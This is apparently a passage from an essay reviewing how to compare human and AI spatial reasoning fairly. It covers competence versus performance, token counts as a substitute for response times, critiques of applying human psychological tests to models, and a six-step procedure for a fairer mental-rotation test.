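Poor image quality is one such obstacle. A model that receives a blurred or shrunken picture may fail a rotation test because it can't make out the shapes. Differences in visual input can also make people and machines seem more different than they are. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, can lead a network to label it a dog. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment in which such changes had to fool networks that received the photograph through a simulated human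 retina. The changes that succeeded were visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called the cat a dog. This suggests that part of the apparent difference in processing had come from the limits of the human eye.

Unequal instructions can greatly affect a comparison between people and models. In one study of complicated sentences, people received training and feedback while language models received neither, and people did better. When Andrew Lampinen later gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. Xu and colleagues' spatial tests may have had the same problem, since worked examples helped the models there too.

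The answer format also affects the result. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether language models can tell that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to check which sentence it gave a higher probability. The probabilities often distinguished good grammar from bad more accurately than the answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet give the correct continuation a higher probability.

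Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the score expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have raised the apparent training gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, even though the model would have learned nothing more about the benchmark's content.

It isn't always clear which obstacles in a test are unrelated to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without software.

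The same defence doesn't work for o3's high score on rotated letters with image tools. A counting program removes an obstacle to solving analogies, but a program that turns pictures does the rotation that the test is meant to measure.

### Performance and competence

Firestone bases his advice on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the correct form. Babies drop their toys, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know something about gravity and drop toys because they lack control of their hands.

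A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak would have been.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, as with the simulated retina, give people a machine's limitation, such as having to choose from the same fixed list of labels, or adapt the task to each. For example, people's ability to recognise a cropped photograph drops suddenly when the visible patch gets too small. Networks showed a sudden drop too when other researchers selected patches for them. In the original experiment, which used patches selected for people,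 networks seemed to get worse gradually.

Some differences between people and networks remain under fair conditions. Firestone cites a study in which nine image-recognition networks were trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. They stayed at or near chance, although they learned other relations easily. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels explains this failure, but it was limited to those particular networks. Networks that Khazoum and colleagues later trained could tell a rotated figure from its mirror image, at least when the rotation was in the picture plane.

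### Is the human process part of the ability?

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. By this definition, a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if people add differently, but one that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, because it can't handle a sum outside the table. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method lacks generality merely because it isn't the human one.

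One objection is that human thought should be the standard for language models because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. Researchers can first look for human abilities in the models, then revise their categories as they learn how the models work. But requiring a model to use human methods would settle by definition whether it has an ability.

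This argument works well for addition but less well for mental rotation, because that term names a process. Someone who solved Shepard and Metzler's problems by listing the direction of each cube and comparing the lists would get them right without rotating anything. This would matter to psychologists, because the experiment was about how people reach the answer. Budny and colleagues similarly ask whether models can work through a picture step by step.

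A result can therefore be evidence that a network can tell a turned object from a mirror image without being evidence that it does so by mental rotation. Millière and Rathkopf's test of generality is enough to support the first claim, but the second requires evidence about the process. The process also matters in practice because it determines where a method will fail. The left-right swap, for example, failed when figures faced sideways.

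### What could replace response time

Response times provided the main evidence that people mentally rotate objects, but a model's response time depends mostly on the hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues instead counted the tokens that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Across seven types of problem, the ones that took people longer also took models more tokens.

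Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the strength of this relationship for one model, DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between tokens and response times averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. They then tested two other models on six types, including 84 problems that required combining relations, and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.91.

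Problem length could explain part of the relationship between the number of tokens a model generates and people's response times, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to repeat. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and people's response times. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, token counts were still related to response times after the researchers controlled for length.

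Hu and Wang's most convincing evidence comes from arithmetic. Adding 27 and 15 requires carrying a ten, while adding 23 and 15 doesn't, although both problems are equally long. People took reliably longer on problems that required carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern. Their main result, that the match with people stays the same when a model runs at low, medium or high effort, is less informative because the effort setting hardly changed the number of tokens in most tasks.

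Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models use more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people show the opposite pattern, a difference that averages can hide. Token counts may therefore reflect how hard a problem is without reflecting how people divide their effort.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that even a close match wouldn't show that people and models work in the same way, and that response times also include the time spent seeing, reading and pressing a button. De Varda notes that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably happens elsewhere. A model might work out how a rotated object looks without writing anything about it.

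None of these studies tested rotation. Researchers could fit Shepard and Metzler's equation to token counts instead of seconds:

tokens = a + b × angle

If b were above zero, the model would write more reasoning for larger angles. But it could do so because it checked its answer more often, without rotating anything. The measure would also tell us little about models that mostly guess, as those in Budny and colleagues' study seemed to do on rotated letters.

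Another option is to count steps. When Khazoum and colleagues let people turn a figure by hand, people answered soon after the last turn, in about the time they needed when the figures had matched from the start, which suggests they had no more turning to do. Steps are therefore more directly connected to time than tokens are, though only for turns made by hand.

Some experimental language models repeat an internal calculation before answering, and researchers can count the repetitions. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that was asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The number of repetitions such a model needs at each angle might be a better substitute for response time than the length of its text.

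Accuracy at each angle is the easiest measure to collect, but it has the weakest link to effort. In another of Budny and colleagues' experiments, people and models had to find the odd one out among six geometric drawings. Models were less accurate on the concepts that took people longer (correlation −0.73), but also on the ones people got wrong more often (correlation 0.75 between the two accuracies). Some concepts may be harder for both people and models, for different reasons. Aubret and Triesch also showed that accuracy can fall smoothly with angle in a network that can't rotate anything.

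### Vision-language models as models of people

Khemlani and colleagues give three reasons why vision-language models are unsuitable as models of human cognition:

- A single trained system handles everything from the picture to the answer, so it gives psychologists few predictions about the stages in between.
- Pictures and words have no common format like a mental model, so nothing guarantees that the system will draw consistent conclusions from them. The researchers blame this for failures at simple tasks, such as recognising that if A is left of B, then B is right of A.
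- The predictions that psychologists can derive are fragile, and don't reflect the limits of human memory.

The complaint about intermediate stages is weaker for open models, since Qin and colleagues' mosaic experiments tested when a model joins two statements. A model might also have learned a common format even though nothing guarantees that it has one. The argument about memory is stronger. People probably miss a second layout partly because it is hard to keep two in mind, but a language model can look back at the whole description, so if it makes the same mistake, it may do so for another reason.

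All three arguments are about explaining human thought. A system can reason well about space even if it is a poor explanation of how people do so.

### The case for dropping human tests

Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits in AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Similarly, a psychological test will always produce a score for a language model, but psychologists calibrated the test on people, and the model may not have the trait at all.

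They also object that many comparisons were almost certain to find that models resemble people. On personality tests with answers from 1 to 5, people's average scores are often near the middle. A model can get a similar average without having a personality. If it answers 4 to every item and the scoring reverses half of them, turning those 4s into 2s, its average is 3. Xu and colleagues' comparison of spatial abilities had the same weakness, because guessing would have produced a similar result.

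The alternative is to build tests around the ways AI models differ from one another. In 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence* similarly proposed using psychologists' methods of test design but not their existing tests.

Sühr and colleagues concede that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, accuracies changed but the order of the models stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows what population to use when calibrating tests made for AI. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many are variants of a few originals. Replacing human tests therefore wouldn't by itself make scores easier to interpret.

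Their argument is also stronger against comparing a model's scores with people's than against studying how a single model performs. To say that a model has above-average spatial ability, researchers need a scale that means the same thing for models and people. Shepard and Metzler didn't need such a scale to study how response times changed with the angle of rotation. Researchers can do the same kind of experiment with a single network, provided they don't assume that a pattern similar to the human one must have a similar cause.

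### A procedure for a fairer test

Prunty and colleagues already included several safeguards in their study of perspective-taking. A rotation test with cube figures could use the same ones and add others:

1. Check that the model can see the items and follow the instructions. It should be able to describe each figure, recognise two identical figures at the same orientation, and answer in the required format. A version in text helps to separate trouble with pictures from trouble with space. The researchers should also remove the pictures, and train a text-only model on the questions as Brown and colleagues did.

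2. Generate new figures, so that the model can't have seen them in training. Each figure should appear equally often with its copy and its mirror image.

3. Vary the angle in small steps over a full turn, in depth as well as in the picture plane. Scores should be reported separately for each angle, since an average can hide a rule that works only at 90° or 180°.

4. Give the same items and instructions to people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, stress that claims about machines depend on rigorous human data for the same task. Otherwise researchers may compare a machine with an idealised person, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". The conditions should match too. If the model can reread a description, people should be able to as well.

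5. Compare which items people and the model get wrong. Suppose people are right on 80% of the items and the model on 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 56% of the items and both wrong on 6%, so they would match on 62%. If they actually match on 81%, the agreement beyond chance is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. The items must be hard enough to produce plenty of mistakes. Khazoum and colleagues had too few for a reliable comparison.

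6. Change the model's internal states and see whether its answers change. If a network turns a figure gradually, its state partway through should resemble its state for the same figure at an intermediate angle. Finding such a state isn't enough, because Millière and Rathkopf warn that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Researchers would have to replace the state with one from the mirror image and check whether the answer switches between "same" and "different". They can do this only with access to the network's internals, which the companies behind GPT-6 Astra and other closed models don't give to outsiders.
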